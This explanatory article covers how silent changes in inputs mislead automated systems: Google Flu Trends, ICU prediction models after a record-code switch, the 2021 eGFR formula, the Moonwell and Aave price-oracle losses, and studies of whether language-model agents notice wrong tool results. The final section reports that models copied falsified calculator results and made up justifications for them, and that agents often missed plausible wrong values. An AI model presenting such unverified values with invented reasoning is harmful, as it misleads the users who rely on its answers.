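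Other researchers had developed similar designs earlier. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) reselected the searches and refitted their model every week as CDC reports arrived. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) combined searches with past flu levels in a model that adapts to changes in search behaviour. The model outperformed the last version of Flu Trends.

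### A slow change with a weekly answer

The meaning of a search for flu changed gradually. Google's engineers released their changes in small pieces, each an improvement for the people using the page, and users adjusted their habits as they went. Engineers usually call this kind of gradual change concept drift, and a filter for sudden spikes is badly suited to catching it. The errors did not grow steadily, however. Kandula and Shaman found that squared error across the regions was higher in 2010–11 than in 2011–12, partly because squared error tends to be lower in a mild season like 2011–12. The errors then jumped in 2012–13.

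The CDC's count could reveal the error because it came from doctors and did not depend on the search engine. The count and Google's estimates were both public, so anyone could compare them. On 26 January 2013, during the flu season, Keith Winstein of MIT plotted them together in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* and showed a gap of 6.3 percentage points.

Google's engineers had the same figures, but the way they judged the model made the earlier errors look small. They reviewed it after each season and cared more about when flu started and peaked than about how much there was. Measured in percentage points, the error in early January 2012 was only 1.13, because there was little flu then. Correlation, a common measure of the model's success, does not detect this type of error, since an estimate that is always double the truth correlates perfectly with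 it. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates still accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures in 2012–13. They also found that the model had put the start of the season eight weeks too early in both that winter and the one before, so even a check on timing would have given the engineers reason to doubt it.

The CDC's count measures visits to the doctor, and people's willingness to go can change too. Cook and colleagues noted that people with mild symptoms went more readily than usual in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic. The count was still accurate enough to reveal an error of 100% in Flu Trends. Google also hoped that Flu Trends would help countries with no official flu tracking. An estimate would have been more valuable there than in the United States, but nobody would have had the weekly count needed to correct it.

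## Hospital prediction models after a change of record system or formula

In 2008 the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced their record system, and the code for every bedside measurement changed. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to code 220045. The measurements themselves stayed the same, unlike the flu searches, whose meaning drifted while their wording stayed the same. A prediction model that had learned to use code 211 would no longer receive any data under it. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used the hospital's old records to test how badly such a model would perform. The models in the study were experimental and were not used to guide treatment.

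The records come from a widely used research database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adult patients who spent time in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Each row of the main table gives a measurement and an item code, and a separate dictionary gives the name for each code. To protect privacy, the database's builders shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. Most researchers therefore didn't know which year a patient came from, and they tested their models on a random mix of years. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the real years.

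### Training on earlier years and testing on later ones

The researchers selected 21,877 first stays in intensive care, each lasting at least 36 hours. Their models used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days. Of these patients, 7.4% died in intensive care. The inputs were the patient's gender and race and hourly values for 181 item codes, covering laboratory results and vital signs. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing, because staff don't take every measurement every hour. The researchers filled gaps with the last known value. They also added inputs for whether a measurement was taken in that hour and how long it had been since the last one.

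The researchers tried four types of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest averages many decision trees. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for sequences, and GRU-D is designed to allow for missing values. Each type was trained in three ways: once on 2001–2002 data, retrained every year on the previous year alone, and retrained every year on all earlier years. In the third, a model tested on 2009 data was trained on data from 2001 to 2008.

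They scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the first task, this is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose the model gave risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two who survived. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so doubling every risk would leave it unchanged, just as correlation did not show that Google's flu estimates were twice too high.

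The table gives the results for predicting death when the models were retrained each year on all earlier data. The drop is the difference between the results for 2003, the first test year, and those for the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Largest drop, original codes | Average AUROC, merged codes | Largest drop, merged codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
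| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With the original codes, performance fell quickly after the switch in 2008. The random forest had the best average performance but also the largest drop. Performance in predicting long stays fell less, by 0.10 for the random forest, but those predictions had never been very good.

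Yearly retraining did not help much at first, presumably because most of the training data still came from years before the new codes existed. Only GRU-D began to recover, and it needed about two years of new data.

The switch also changed the meaning of a missing value. Before 2008, a gap under code 211 meant that nobody had charted the patient's heart rate in that hour. Afterwards, code 211 was empty for every patient in every hour, because heart rate had a different code. The models had a procedure for filling gaps, so they could still estimate each patient's risk without reporting an error. Counting how often each code appeared would have revealed the problem immediately.

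The usual test, which shuffles records across years, showed little of the drop in performance. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on shuffled records but averaged 0.76 when it had to predict later years. Shuffling puts both sets of codes into the training data, but a model in use before the switch could have trained only on the first set.

### Merging two codes into one concept

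To repair the inputs, Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to sort the 181 codes by hand into 68 groups, each for one clinical concept such as heart rate or white blood cell count. They converted all the values in a group to the same unit and averaged those recorded in the same hour. The models then received the 68 averages instead of the item codes.

Take two patients with a heart rate of 112, one treated in 2007 and the other in 2009:

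| Patient | Code 211 | Code 220045 | Merged "heart rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 112 | missing | 112 |
| 2009 | missing | 112 | 112 |

A model trained on the original codes up to 2007 has learned how a heart rate of 112 under code 211 relates to a patient's risk. Its training data had no values under code 220045, so the second patient's fast heart rate has no proper effect on the prediction. A model trained on the merged column treats the two patients alike. The same applies to white blood cell count, which had three codes in the old system (861, 1127 and 1542) and has one in the new system (220546).

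In the earlier notation, the repair adds a translation *m* between the signal and the model, chosen so that *m*(*e′*(*s*)) = *m*(*e*(*s*)). The model's own rule can then stay the same. This translation is practical and built by hand, but it resembles the formal maps between ontologies that AI alignment theorists have proposed.

Merging reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.29 to 0.06 for deaths and from 0.10 to 0.03 for long stays. These smaller drops are better evidence than the higher averages that merging repaired the effects of the switch, because merging also left the models with fewer columns and fewer gaps in each, which could raise the averages on its own. Even with the years shuffled, merging raised logistic regression's score from 0.71 to 0.85. Some of that gain may also come from repairing the effects of the switch, since the shuffled records split each measurement between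 old and new codes.

The groups depend on judgement. Nestor and colleagues put glucose measurements from finger sticks, serum and whole blood into one category. This fills many gaps in the data, but the model's input no longer shows which test a doctor chose. The groups also fit only this database, so another hospital would need its own.

They tried two automatic substitutes. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses many columns into a few, did worse than leaving the codes alone. The other matched words in each code's description to a medical dictionary. It helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM did not recover.

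Language models have since made automatic matching easier. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a project that had to match a single standard code for paracetamol in US data to hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. Its researchers asked a language model for the closest standard code, a confidence score and a short reason, which give a human checker a place to start. Checking matters because a wrong match silently changes the meaning of an input, so the repair can introduce new errors. Laboratory tests are harder to match than drugs. In *ArcMAP*, a study of names used in Britain's National Health Service, the best method's first choice was right for 92.9% of medications but only 43.8% of laboratory tests. The correct test was among the top five choices 86.7% of the time. The laboratory figures come from Claude 3.7, a model from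 early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

### Reading descriptions instead of codes

The dictionary describes both code 211 and code 220045 as "Heart Rate", so a model that used the descriptions would not need anyone to merge the codes. *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding* (2021) proposed this approach. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar descriptions get similar lists. A prediction model then uses the embeddings in place of the codes.

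The closest test of a pure renaming comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patients' histories written with standard medical names, then rewrote the same histories with the hospital's own names. The two sets of descriptions had only two entries in common. Across 74 prediction tasks, the average AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a model trained on the hospital's names. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with random numbers, so that the embeddings of two names for the same medical test were unrelated, the score after renaming was 0.780. Much of the model's ability to handle the new names therefore came from the wording of the descriptions. A comparison model with a fixed list of codes could not process the renamed histories at all.

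These scores probably overstate how well the method would protect against a silent change. After the renaming, Guo and colleagues froze the main model but refitted its last layer for each task, using patients whose outcomes they knew and whose histories already had the new names. A hospital whose names changed overnight would not yet have such patients. The refitting also explains how random numbers could score as high as 0.780.

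The same caution applies when a model moves to another hospital. The fixed-code model from Toronto discarded 69% of the events in the Boston records because it had no entry for them. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports almost the same share for a similar move. After refitting, the Toronto model still averaged 0.810 in Boston, not far below the text-based model's 0.823. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small gap in UK data in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. Their fixed-code model had entries for only 16% of the codes and scored 0.736, while a text-based model scored 0.751. When they limited the text-based model to the same 16% of codes, it scored 0.743, so about half of its advantage came from the other codes.

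In *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) trained a text-based model in the UK and evaluated it in Finland and the United States. They measured its gain in the C-index, a measure related to AUROC for predictions of when an event will happen. The gain was 88% larger in Finland and 47% larger in the United States than the gain from models that ignored the wording.

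The largest difference between text and codes comes from a study of the Boston hospital alone, with no change of record system. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, gave the same language model either descriptions or bare codes and asked it to predict deaths in intensive care. It scored 0.887 with descriptions and 0.772 with codes. However, a smaller model built for codes scored 0.866 on the same task, so much of the gap seems to come from giving codes to a model designed for language. Scrambling the descriptions, so that each event had another event's name, also reduced performance substantially. A model that relies on names would have no protection against roughly the same problem if a new system reused old names for other measurements.

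A description also tells a model little about the number beside it. Guo and colleagues handled numbers separately, and their method happens to resist one kind of change. Where the record included a normal range for a test, they replaced the result *v* with its position in that range,

(*v* − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

If a laboratory changes its unit and reports both the result and the range in the new unit, the conversion factor cancels and the model receives the same number as before. If the range stays in the old unit, the number changes. For tests with no range, the model received the logarithm of the raw value, so a change of unit would change that input.

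### A kidney formula that changed under the same name

Some changes alter a measurement's value but not its name, unit or normal range. In 2021 American kidney specialists adopted a new formula for the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The previous formula, from 2009, also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The specialists removed this factor because race is a social category, not a biological one. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that they also re-estimated the other constants, so the estimate changed for everyone.

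For a man whose creatinine level *c* is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula, as given in QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI*, is

eGFR = 141 × (*c*/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

The new one, from the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, is

eGFR = 142 × (*c*/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

Both give millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. Consider a Black man of 60 with a creatinine level of 1.4. The old formula gives 141 × 0.586 × 0.656 × 1.159, or 62.8. The new one gives 142 × 0.588 × 0.689, or 57.5. A result below 60 is one of the usual signs of chronic kidney disease, so the same blood sample now puts him on the other side of the line. A white man of the same age with a creatinine level of 1.3 crosses it in the opposite direction:

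| Man aged 60 | Creatinine | eGFR, 2009 formula | eGFR, 2021 formula | Below 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.4 | 62.8 | 57.5 | no, then yes |
| White | 1.3 | 59.3 | 62.9 | yes, then no |

Tufts Medicine's *Implementation of 2021 CKD EPI Equations* (2021) told laboratories to program the new formula into their information systems, and doctors could read about the reasons for the change. But software that receives only a field named "eGFR" gets no indication that the formula has changed. A rule that alerts a doctor when eGFR falls below 60 would start to alert for the first man and stop for the second.

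Whether that is a fault depends on what the software is for. According to *When equations disagree*, the new formula is more accurate for Black Americans but tends to overestimate kidney function in other patients. A hospital may want its alerts to follow the new estimate. But a prediction model trained on the old estimates still applies the weights it learned from them, just as the controller kept subtracting 2 degrees after somebody repaired its thermometer. Doctors also use eGFR to set drug doses and list patients for a transplant, according to NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, so a mistake can matter a good deal.

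The overall effect depends heavily on who the patients are. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* calculated that the new formula moved more than 5 million American adults to a different stage of kidney disease. The share with an eGFR below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black people and fell from 7.5% to 5.9% among everyone else. In one of the groups examined in *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for the disease. In Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found almost no difference in the overall classification of 21,617 adults. Because eGFR moves in opposite directions for Black patients and others, checking the average for all patients could miss much of the change. Separate averages for the two groups would show it more clearly.

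Merging codes would not help, and it could do harm. Suppose a laboratory gave the new estimate its own code. Anyone applying the method that worked for heart rate would group the old and new codes as "eGFR", because both estimate the same thing. The merged column would mix results from two formulas and lose the new code, which was the only visible sign of the change. A model that used code descriptions would have the same problem unless the descriptions named the formula. If the record still contains the creatinine result, which does not depend on either formula, an engineer can use it to recalculate the version of eGFR that the model was trained on.

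### When doctors' habits change

A shared vocabulary also can't correct for a change in what doctors and nurses choose to measure. In the Boston records, staff suddenly started charting one type of blood pressure reading much more often in 2004, four years before the new system arrived. The reading's code stayed the same, but the models of Nestor and colleagues also used whether anyone had taken a measurement, and that information now had a different meaning.

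*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that covered about 42.9 million hospital stays and used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Even without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, their results came close to those published for models with full records. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a test order is a sign of how ill the patient seems.

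Suppose doctors order a blood test for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 die. Of the 900 patients without the test, 27 die. A model whose only input is whether the test was ordered learns a risk of 20% for patients with the test and 3% for the rest. The hospital then makes the test routine for everyone. The test keeps its name, code and unit, and each result is correct. As before, 47 of every 1,000 patients die (4.7%), but the model now gives all of them a risk of 20%. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 because every patient gets the same risk.

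Predictions that depend on local habits may also become less accurate when a model is used in another country. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) moved models trained on Taiwanese insurance records to American hospitals. Predictions of diseases such as lupus and pancreatic cancer transferred well, while predictions of admission to intensive care and of readmission seemed to depend more on how each institution worked. The researchers thought this was because diseases have similar biological warning signs everywhere, whereas admissions also depend on local rules and available beds, but they did not test this explanation directly.

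In the blood test example, no conversion can restore the old signal, because the records no longer show which patients the doctors were worried about. The hospital has to either drop the test order as an input or retrain the model on patients treated since the test became routine. It can't retrain until those patients' outcomes are known.

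## Moonwell, February 2026: a price in ether read as a price in dollars

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on blockchains. On 15 February 2026, its programs began receiving the price of a token called cbETH in ether, another cryptocurrency, instead of in dollars. They still treated the number as dollars, so the recorded price fell from about $2,200 to $1.12, and Moonwell had no quick way to stop them. Automated traders seized 1,096 cbETH from borrowers, and Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of loans that borrowers were unlikely to repay.

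### Collateral, liquidation and price feeds

Moonwell lends against collateral, without checking who its borrowers are or what they earn. A borrower deposits one token and can then borrow other tokens worth up to a fixed fraction of the deposit's value. Other customers supply the borrowed tokens and earn interest on them.

If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral worth that amount plus a small bonus. This is called liquidation, and it protects the lenders because the debt shrinks while the collateral is still worth more than the loan. The bonus attracts automated trading programs (bots) that watch for loans that have crossed the limit.

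All of this depends on prices, which a program on a blockchain can't look up directly. It relies on an oracle, which Cryptonewz (2026) describes as a tool that fetches outside data and adds it to the blockchain.

A cbETH stands for ether that the exchange Coinbase has locked up to earn rewards. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether by February 2026. Its price in dollars is therefore a product:

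dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether).

With ether at about $1,964, one cbETH was worth 1.12 × $1,964, or roughly $2,200. The oracle company Chainlink publishes the ratio of cbETH to ether as a separate feed. The feed's page, *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, lists ether as the quote asset, meaning the unit of the answer, but it gives the product type as "Price", with "Exchange rate" only as a sub-type. A careful reader could find the unit there, but a program that reads the feed as a plain number gets only 1.12.

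### A liquidation that followed the rules

The change came from proposal MIP-X43, which took effect at 18:01 UTC. Rekt's *Moonwell* explains that the proposal placed new Chainlink contracts between the price feeds and the lending markets so that Moonwell could keep some of the profit that traders make from price updates. For cbETH, the new setup used the token's ratio to ether without multiplying it by ether's price in dollars. Chainlink's number was correct, and the lending rules had not changed. The reported price was too low by a factor of almost 2,000, compared with an error factor of 4.45 for the Mars Climate Orbiter.

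Suppose a borrower has deposited 10 cbETH and borrowed $10,000. To keep the numbers simple, assume loans can reach 80% of the collateral's value and the liquidation bonus is 10%.

| | cbETH at $2,200 | cbETH at $1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 10 cbETH | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Largest loan allowed | $17,600 | $8.96 |
| Actual loan | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Liquidation allowed? | no | yes |
| Repayment needed to take all 10 cbETH | none possible | $10.18 |

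At the false price, a bot repays $10.18 of the debt and receives collateral worth 10% more, or $11.20, which is all 10 cbETH. It can sell them elsewhere for $22,000. The rules allowed the liquidation because the loan exceeded its limit at the false price, and the amount seized was correct for that price.

The bot's gain comes from the borrower and the lenders. The borrower loses $22,000 of collateral but keeps the borrowed $10,000, a net loss of about $12,000. The remaining debt of $9,989.82 has no collateral behind it, so the borrower has no reason to repay it, and the lenders bear it as bad debt.

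Other users exploited the same price by borrowing cbETH. Someone who deposited $1,000 in another token could borrow up to $800 worth of cbETH, which at $1.12 each came to 714 cbETH, actually worth about $1.57 million. Moonwell's bad debt totaled $1,779,045 across eleven tokens, and the largest part, $1,033,393, was in cbETH. Most of the cbETH debt presumably came from this kind of borrowing, since people who post cbETH as collateral usually want to borrow something else.

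### Four minutes and five days

Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the false price within four minutes and cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to 0.01. This stopped new borrowing at that price, but it didn't protect existing borrowers from liquidation, because a liquidation is a repayment and the borrowing limit doesn't apply to it. The bots had started liquidating loans in the same block (batch of transactions) in which the false price appeared, and they continued after the limit was cut.

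Moonwell needed another vote and a waiting period to correct the feed. In its post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, Moonwell put the total at five days and wrote that this delay "could not be bypassed".

Such delays let users inspect a change and withdraw their money before it takes effect, and they make it harder for somebody who gains control of a vote to rewrite the prices overnight. MIP-X43 presumably went through the same procedure, in which case users could have inspected the faulty setting for days before it did any harm. Once the setting was live, the delay prevented a quick correction. A faster one would have spared the borrowers whose collateral the bots took later, but even a correction within four minutes would have been too late for the first ones.

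Moonwell then proposed to compensate the borrowers who had lost collateral. MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) put the 181 borrowers' losses at about $2.68 million. At the market price of about $2,200, 1,096 cbETH were worth only $2.41 million, so the plan, which runs to 18 February, probably covers more liquidations than the first count did. Moonwell would pay about $310,000 immediately and the rest over twelve months, partly from the oracle revenue that MIP-X43 was meant to collect.

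The people who had lent out their cbETH were still waiting in August. According to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*, some who had never been liquidated could not withdraw their deposits, and users were still arguing over who should pay.

### The review and the AI co-author

The faulty setting had passed every review. It was in pull request 578 on GitHub, where Moonwell's developers share their work. A pull request is a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main program. By Rekt's account, GitHub's AI assistant Copilot examined all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast on the proposal were in favour.

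The code also listed Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, as a co-author. Pashov, a security auditor, pointed this out, and the story quickly became about "vibe coding", or building software by telling an AI model what you want and checking little of the result. ForkLog's *Vibe Coding via Claude Opus Leads to Moonwell DeFi Project Breach* (2026) blamed vibe coding in its headline and called the loss a "breach", although nobody had broken in. A machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), classed the loss as an AI incident because the faulty code had an AI co-author and the harm had already happened.

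It is not clear that Claude wrote the faulty line. Rekt's list of the model's contributions includes some error handling, the removal of unused code and a stricter test of the prices, but not the choice of feed for cbETH. The same article still concludes that "the AI made the error". A co-author credit covers a whole set of changes, so it doesn't show who wrote a particular line.

Whoever directed the work on the stricter test was thinking about faulty prices, but the test required only that each price be greater than zero. It would catch a negative price but not a price of 1.12.

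Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin thought the AI's part did matter, because AI "is really good at convincing you that your code is good". Rekt similarly suggests that a human developer might have found a price of $1.12 odd, though human reviewers approved this change. The volume of changes is a better argument. Protos mentions that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, in the previous week, and nobody can check that many carefully, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

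Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy disagreed, arguing that automated tests should catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that Moonwell had tests but none for "price sanity". Ohtamaa also gave the pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was wrong and why it distorted the ETH rate. The question told Claude that an oracle address was wrong and that it affected the ETH rate, so the exercise is weak evidence of what Claude would find in an ordinary review.

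Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that Pashov, the auditor who first blamed the model, later said that senior developers could have made the mistake too, and criticised the project's testing instead.

Ohtamaa's argument about testing is convincing here because the error was so large. A test could have run the proposal on a copy of the blockchain, read the new price of cbETH and failed if the price lay outside, say, $500 to $10,000. The person writing the test would not have needed to know which feed the code used or what unit it was in. Any price from a public exchange would have been enough to set the limits.

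Moonwell also had a recent reason to want such a test, because in November 2025 a feed had valued the token wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* (2025) reports that an attacker was borrowing against the token within 30 seconds. Testing a proposal before launch would not have caught that error, because the feed went wrong while it was in use. Moonwell would have needed to check prices as they arrived, and Ohtamaa found no such check in the live system either.

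Comparing a price with the market's also has limits, because the market price can be manipulated. In August 2026 an attacker pushed up the market price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, and borrowed real assets against it, and Moonwell lost about $8.7 million. A test that compared Moonwell's price for MAMO with the market price might well have passed.

### Aave's smaller error

On 10 March 2026, less than a month after the cbETH error, the lending service Aave priced the token wstETH about 2.85% too low, which led to about $26 million of liquidations. Like cbETH, wstETH represents ether locked up for rewards. Aave calculates its price from an exchange rate, which was then about 1.2288, and the dollar price of ether.

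An attacker who could inflate that exchange rate could borrow too much against the token, so Aave limits how high it can go:

maximum rate = stored rate + growth per second × (seconds since the stored date).

If the live rate is above the maximum, Aave uses the maximum. The formula treats the stored rate as the true rate on the stored date, so the two must match.

Chaos Labs, a risk-management firm, ran a program meant to keep the stored rate and its date current. Its *Post-Mortem* explains that the program tried to raise the stored rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the rate seven days earlier. The blockchain contract allowed an increase of only 3% every three days, so the stored rate rose to 1.1919. The contract did not limit changes to the date, which was set to seven days before the update. Adding a week's growth to 1.1919 gave a maximum of 1.1939, which Aave used instead of the live rate of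 about 1.2288.

The old values had been harmless together because the stored rate and its date were both more than a year out of date, and the formula made up for this by adding more than a year's growth. The update paired a rate that was still too low with a date that was nearly current. Each number was valid on its own, and the 3% limit that caused the mismatch was a safeguard against sudden changes.

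Many of the affected borrowers had put up wstETH to borrow ether. Aave allows large loans of this kind because the two tokens' prices normally move together. Aave measures a loan's safety by its health factor, which is roughly the largest debt the collateral can support divided by the actual debt. Bots can liquidate a loan when its health factor drops below 1. A loan at 1.02 fell to about 0.99 when the price dropped.

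An early report, LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), gives the prices just before and after the update. LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, later deferred to Chaos Labs' account, but the two agree closely on the losses. The dollar price of wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, with ether unchanged at $2,062.71. Aave's bonus for these loans was 1%, so a bot that repaid 100 ether received

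100 × 2,062.71 / 2,462.77 × 1.01 = 84.6 wstETH.

At the earlier price those were worth about $214,400, and the 100 ether had cost $206,271. The bot made about 4% on its outlay, instead of the 1% it would have made at the correct price. Across 34 accounts, liquidators gained about 499 ether (about $1.03 million) at the borrowers' expense. The $26 million that The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) gives as the accounts' combined loss is the amount liquidated, and the borrowers' debts shrank along with their collateral.

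| | Moonwell, February | Aave, March |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the price | 99.9% too low | about 2.85% too low |
| Collateral seized | 1,096 cbETH | 10,938 wstETH |
| Bad debt | $1.78 million | none |
| Time needed to correct the price | five days | 4 hours 8 minutes |

Aave corrected its price far sooner than Moonwell could, but this made little difference. LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations, all within about two minutes of the faulty update. Rekt's *Aave* reports that the update had gone live without human review, one block after Chaos Labs' program submitted it.

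A loose test of the dollar price would have caught the error at Moonwell but missed this one, because ether can move by 3% in a day. The exchange rate is much steadier. In a reply under its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs put the rate's normal change at 0.06% to 0.08% a week. A fall of 2.85% is about forty times that, and in the opposite direction.

The live rate was also available on the blockchain when the program made its update. This was the program's first update, about two hours after Aave's voters authorised it. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a response in the same discussion, pointed out that Chaos Labs could have caught the error by checking that the new maximum was above the live rate, or by simulating the update first.

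Chaos Labs at first called the incident a configuration problem and denied any flaw in the design. LlamaRisk replied that the contract's 3% limit was known and fixed, and that the program was supposed to produce updates within it. LlamaRisk had an interest in the argument because it was asking for the power to co-sign such updates, but it seems right on this point. Chaos Labs later accepted responsibility and said it would add a check of the new maximum against the current rate.

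Some users also wanted Aave to pause liquidations automatically when a price dropped in this way. Chaos Labs answered that this could defeat the purpose of the limit. If an attacker inflates the live rate, the maximum has to stay below it, and Aave has to use the maximum. A program that checks only whether the live rate is above the maximum can't distinguish an attack from a maximum that somebody set too low.

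## Experiments on whether language-model agents notice wrong tool results

Moonwell's programs could not recognize that a cbETH price of $1.12 was implausible, but a language model might, because its training text contains many prices. Many companies now use language models as agents, which choose one action after another until they finish a task. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether such agents detect errors in the data they act on. The agents usually detect error messages but are much less reliable at detecting wrong values in the usual format.

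### What the agent receives

An agent acts by calling tools. Suppose a user asks what 12 shares of a company are worth in dollars. The model writes a request naming a price tool and the company. Software outside the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. If the result is "price: 50", the model multiplies 50 by 12 and answers $600.

If the price service is down, the added text is an error such as "timeout", and the model can tell from reading it that it has no price. If the service has instead switched to euros, and a euro is worth $1.25, the result is "price: 40", in the same format as before, and the model answers $480. The model can't detect this problem from the result alone. It has to compare the 40 with something else, such as a price from earlier in the conversation or the result of a second tool.

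### A faulty calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models received wrong answers from a calculator. The researchers generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three random whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). They falsified each of the calculator's results by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign, so a correct 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. They then gave the models each problem together with its false result.

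The models tended to copy the false result and make up a justification for it. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the models achieved without a calculator. The researchers then added a short warning, "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers", and asked the models to verify the calculator's output. The table gives the share of problems each model answered correctly with the faulty calculator when it reasoned step by step.

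| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject a result, and half of the 600 results were correct. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, they judged between 62% and 92% of the results correctly, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. With a warning, the smaller models also rejected many correct results, so some of their improvement in catching errors came from rejecting more results whether or not they were correct.

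These models are old now, and wrong arithmetic results are unusually easy to notice because a model can often do the sum itself, whereas an agent that looks up a share price can't calculate the answer.

### Noticing

An agent that receives a wrong value may notice the error, tell the user, recover the right value and finish the task. It can do some of these without the others, and the 2026 experiments measure them in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

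Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing separately. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as share trading, travel booking and car controls. It tested six models in three pairs, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and a model that answers more directly.

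In each faulty trial, Kraishan's software interfered with one tool call. Three of the four fault types produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong result, because the software had changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The analysis covers 1,694 of the 1,920 trials. In the others, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

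Another language model then read each tool result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model was not told whether there was a fault. Its judgments matched a human's in 86% of the 92 trials that both judged. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

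The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so they would probably have made some of the reports counted in the 58.8% even if the values had been correct. If false alarms are equally common whether or not a value is wrong, the agents recognised only about 44% of the wrong values.

The reasoning models noticed the faults 9.3 percentage points less often overall than their more direct counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no more often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen. Three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule about reasoning models.

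*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates of noticing in agents that do online-shopping work, such as recommending products or suggesting topics for a live sales broadcast. The researchers took recordings of nine automated workflows already in use at a company and stopped each recording at a value that affected the outcome. A model then continued from that point with the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an error. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were each tested on 167 cases with all three versions, for 501 runs per model. Because every model started each case from the same history, differences in their earlier decisions could not affect the comparison.

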